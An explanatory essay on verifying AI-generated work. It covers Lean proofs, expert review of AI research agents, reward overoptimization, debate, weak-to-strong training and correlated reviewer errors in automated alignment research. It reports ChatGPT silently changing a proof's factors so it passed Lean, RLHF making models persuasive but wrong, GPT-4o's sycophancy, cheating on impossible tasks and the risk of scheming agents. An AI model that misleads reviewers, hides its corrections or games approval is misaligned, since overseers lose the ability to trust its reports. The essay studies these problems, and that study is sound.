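A Lean proof can also be correct while the written argument beside it is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), but the proof factored it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 when *x* is 0. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the right factors without saying so and returned a proof that Lean accepted. A user who saw only that the proof had passed could easily conclude that the original argument was sound.

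Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the written proof to be right, not that the written proof is wrong.

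How much this matters depends on the target. The formal proof is enough to show that the theorem is true, once someone has checked the statement. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen himself thinks the code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger lemma in other work has no formal guarantee that it holds.

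Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve. This result is about all possible texts. People can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues do, just as they can tell that many particular programs stop.

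Outsiders can't make even that comparison for another OpenAI claim. In October the company said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### Expert review

Work without a formal version has to be checked by people who know the subject. First Proof is a set of ten research problems that mathematicians assembled to see whether AI systems could write proofs that people can check. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without experts. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that checking had been difficult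 partly because the models made mistakes that no human who understood the words would make. Referees know where people tend to make mistakes, but this helps them less when the mistakes are unfamiliar. For a later round, the organisers paid graders to meet for two days. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use. The papers' original authors, who were unusually well placed to judge the results, graded them as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They gave scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

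The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was poor. One agent was looking for a signal inside a model that would reveal when the model's data had changed. It tried a few signals without success and concluded that the model's internals offered no advantage. The reviewer, who had spent months on the same question, called this a huge leap. A referee with only an afternoon to review the work might well have accepted it as a careful negative result.

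These reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Any of these factors could have lowered the scores, but they can't explain all the faults, because both papers broke the conference's page limit and one had no figures in its main text. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, although a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways. Stronger models already exist, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

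They also had AI reviewers read the drafts. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents never recommended acceptance in their self-reviews, and they raised many of the faults that the humans raised later. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Distinguishing a discerning reviewer from one that rejects everything would require a good paper.

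Ordinary peer review is less informative than review by people who have worked on the question. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. If each committee accepted 25 papers out of 100, they would agree on only 12 or 13 of them. A developer can exploit this inconsistency by submitting many weak papers. If each has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, submitting 20 gives the developer an 88 per cent chance of at least one acceptance to announce.

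### Why approval selects the errors that reviewers miss

Reviewers who see only the finished work can say little more than whether they approve of it. Their approval may be good enough for occasional use, but it becomes less reliable when developers train a model to win it, because training pushes the model toward whatever reviewers approve of, including work with mistakes they don't notice.

Suppose 80 per cent of a model's answers are right, 15 per cent are obviously wrong and 5 per cent are wrong but persuasive. Reviewers approve 80 per cent of the right answers, since some are hedged or hard to follow. They approve 10 per cent of the obviously wrong answers and 95 per cent of the persuasive ones. Each round of training makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often reviewers approved it.

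| Rounds of training | Right | Wrong but persuasive | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% | 81% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% | 84% |
| 20 | 34% | 66% | 90% |

The first two rounds of training improve the answers by removing nearly all the obvious mistakes. After that, training replaces right answers with persuasive wrong ones, while the approval rate keeps rising. Accuracy declines only because reviewers approve persuasive mistakes more often than right answers. If they approved right answers most often, more training of this kind would always help.

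Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a similar rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model play the part of the human, so that they knew the true score of every answer. Smaller reward models learned to imitate its ratings, and the researchers then selected or trained answers to score well with an imitation. When they picked the best of *n* answers, the true score followed

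true score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the output from the original model's. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the true score peaks at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from more answers lowers the true score, even though the imitation's score keeps rising. Larger imitations allowed more selection before the true score began to fall.

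In that experiment the stand-in for the human was right by definition, so the experiment showed the effect of imitating a judge badly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied the mistakes that human judges make themselves. They gave people a few minutes to assess models' answers to questions about long texts, or programs the models had written. Training on feedback made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The models were small even for 2024, and judges with more time would presumably have caught more errors.

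The problem also appeared in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered and agreed with users too much. The update had done well in trials with users. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the behavior.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Reports of cheating on impossible tasks suggest that newer models still try to look successful. Yet when Kirgis and colleagues searched their agents' records, they found no sign of hidden or misrepresented results. The agents had started with attractive claims and dropped them when the data contradicted them. But they gave too much weight to the most lenient of their AI reviewers, whose recommendation they cited in their final reports. Nobody had trained these agents to please the researchers who graded them, so we can't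 tell from this study what such training would do.

### Debate

If a person can't find a mistake in an AI system's work, a second system might be able to point it out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue for different answers, a person picks the winner, and training rewards winning. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

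In theory, perfect debaters could greatly extend the range of questions a judge can settle, by narrowing a dispute to something the judge can check. For example, two models might disagree about the total of 1,048,576 invoices, far too many for the judge to add up. The judge asks each model for the totals of the first half and the second half. Since their overall totals differ, they must disagree on at least one half, which the judge then splits in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single invoice, which the judge can read. The lying model has to invent a figure in every round, and the invoice contradicts the last one.

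In the paper's experiment, a program judged which handwritten digit an image showed after seeing only six of its pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent of the time when two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing them.

Later experiments used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. In Michael and colleagues (2023), the debaters were human, and judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In Khan and colleagues (2024), the debaters were language models. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who answered without help, and model judges were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without help. The judges also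 became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, whereas people become less accurate when a model is rewarded for persuading them unopposed.

These are large gains, but the judges lacked information as well as skill. The debaters could quote the story, and in Khan's experiment a program marked which quotations were genuine, so part of the gain came from seeing the right passages. Kenton and colleagues (2024) added tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the judges had the same material as the debaters. Debate still beat a single adviser, but it beat letting the judge answer alone only on some tasks.

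Judges' existing beliefs also affect how much debate helps. Rahman and colleagues (2025) had models debate disputed claims about COVID-19 in front of judges with mainstream or sceptical views. Debate made judges about 10 points more accurate than a single adviser did. It can apparently correct a mistaken belief to some extent, but sceptics, who most needed correcting, gained only about 5 points, compared with about 15 for judges with mainstream views.

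Debate also requires an honest debater who can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described arguments in which both sides know there is a flaw but neither knows where it is. If an argument has 100 steps and each has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 37 per cent. A judge who examines any single step will probably find nothing wrong with it. And if the debaters are copies of one model, they may both miss the same mistake.

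### Training a strong model on weak labels

Another approach accepts that the labels will contain mistakes and hopes that a capable model will learn what they were aiming at. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on a task and had it label new examples, then trained a much larger model on those labels. The small model stood in for people who supervise a system more capable than they are. They measured

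gap recovered = (student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak model's accuracy)

The ceiling is the large model's score when it trains on true labels. If the weak model scores 60 per cent, the student scores 75 per cent and the ceiling is 90 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap.

The typical student recovered about 25 per cent of the gap on a collection of language tasks when the difference between the models was widest. Changing the training to let the student keep its confident answers when they disagreed with the labels raised this to nearly 80 per cent. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

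The student does better than its labels because it uses knowledge from its earlier training. The labels indicate which task it should do, and random mistakes in them are hard to imitate. But if the weak labels share a mistake, such as calling every invisible cancer benign, a strong student can learn it perfectly. Burns and colleagues warned that future models might imitate human errors more easily than the students in their experiments imitated the small model's errors.

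Calculating the gap recovered also requires true labels, both to find the ceiling and to score the student. Researchers can measure it where they know the answers and hope for a similar result where they don't. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure how well training carries over to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on it.

### Errors that remain undetected

Several AI developers hope to use AI agents for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a version of this plan in which each generation of agents gathers evidence about whether its successor is safe. Researchers combine this evidence into a probability that the successor is not scheming, which here means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the probability is high enough, they deploy the successor, which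 then helps to assess the next one.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan can fail even if every agent is trying to help, setting aside the usual worry that a scheming agent will sabotage the research. Some of the work, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much stronger one, has no clear standard of success, and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Agents trained on reviewers' verdicts will learn whatever errors the reviewers share.

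People also make such errors in their own research. AI errors will probably be harder to spot, because training for approval removes the visible ones, some won't resemble human mistakes, and reviewers may have far more material to check. In one hypothetical example, an agent names a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

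Combining the evidence is a further difficulty. Suppose two reports each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a serious fault. The chance that both miss it is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That is 1 per cent if they are independent and 10 per cent if they always miss the same faults. At a correlation of 0.4, about the level found in panels of model judges, it is 4.6 per cent.

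Extra reports don't help much when they depend on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on one theory of why models behave as they do. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the theory is false, and all ten papers miss the fault when it is, then the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5 per cent. Treating the papers as independent, each with an overall miss rate of 10 per cent, would put that chance at one in ten billion.

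Checking the reports in pairs may not reveal that their errors are related. Suppose four patterns are equally likely: all three reports miss a fault, only the first does, only the second does, or only the third does. Each report then misses the fault half the time, and any two both miss it a quarter of the time, as independent reports would. But all three also miss it a quarter of the time, which is twice as often as independent reports would.

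Scientists have often corrected mistakes of this kind by testing their beliefs against evidence. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an ether, until experiments and then a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment has no safe equivalent, because deploying a dangerous system to test the assessment could be catastrophic. They also expect existing debate methods to struggle, because these methods assume that the answers to small questions combine by simple logic, whereas safety evidence consists of correlated probabilities.

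The argument identifies a way to fail but doesn't show how likely it is. The claim about feedback also applies less to today's models, which often misbehave in ways that people notice and survive, so researchers can learn from those failures. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misbehaviour is often easy to catch now, but they doubt that the lessons will apply to systems that exceed human ability. The evidence so far can't settle this, because nobody has such a system to test.

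### Whether checking is easier than doing

Optimists reply that people don't need to be able to do work to check it. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave this as a reason for confidence in 2022. OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found faults that the agents never managed to fix.

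The reply is right for much work, including some without a clear standard of success. For example, people can tell whether a paragraph reads well even if they couldn't write a better one. But rejecting work is usually easier than accepting it. One flaw is enough to reject a proof, while accepting it requires confidence that every step is correct. The Navier–Stokes check was quick because Lean could confirm each step, but Lean can't show that a safety experiment resembles real use.

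Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, says in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that requiring AI systems to write formally verified output would, in principle, solve most of the problem of convincing but wrong proofs. That seems right for mathematics, once someone has checked the statements being proved. The optimists' case is weakest where the person checking and the person doing the work lack the same information. If nobody knows how a future model will behave, judging a prediction about it is no easier than making one.

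### Choosing a check

Parts of the same work often need different checks. Suppose an AI system writes a report concluding that a new monitoring program will catch sabotage by the developer's next model. Engineers can rerun the experiments and test the code on cases the system hasn't seen. If the report depends on a theorem, they can ask for a Lean proof and have someone who did not write it compare the formal statement with the claim in the report.

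Experts need to judge whether the simulated sabotage resembles what a real model would do. They should work from the original logs instead of the system's summary, and list likely faults themselves before reading the report. At least one should have evidence from another source, such as separate experiments that rest on different assumptions. If the report came from a system trained to win approval, the developer should choose reviewers whose ratings were not used in that training.

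The developer can measure how often reviewers miss faults by planting known ones. Suppose colleagues hide 20 faults in old reports, and two reviewers miss 8 each. If their misses were independent, about 3 of the 20 faults would be missed by both. If both miss the same 6, their joint miss rate is 30 per cent instead of 16, and the developer should use the higher figure. Some of the planted faults should come from AI systems, because people may plant only the kinds they know how to find. The test still can't measure how often reviewers miss a kind of fault that nobody thought to plant.

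That leaves the claim that the next model will behave like the ones in the experiments, which nobody can check in advance. The developer can start by giving the model only work whose results people can reverse, and watch for behaviour that the report ruled out. Each time the developer extends the model's access, it should first have evidence that could have contradicted the report. If a mistake at the next stage could not be undone and the remaining chance of a missed fault is too high, more reports based on the same assumption do not justify going ahead.
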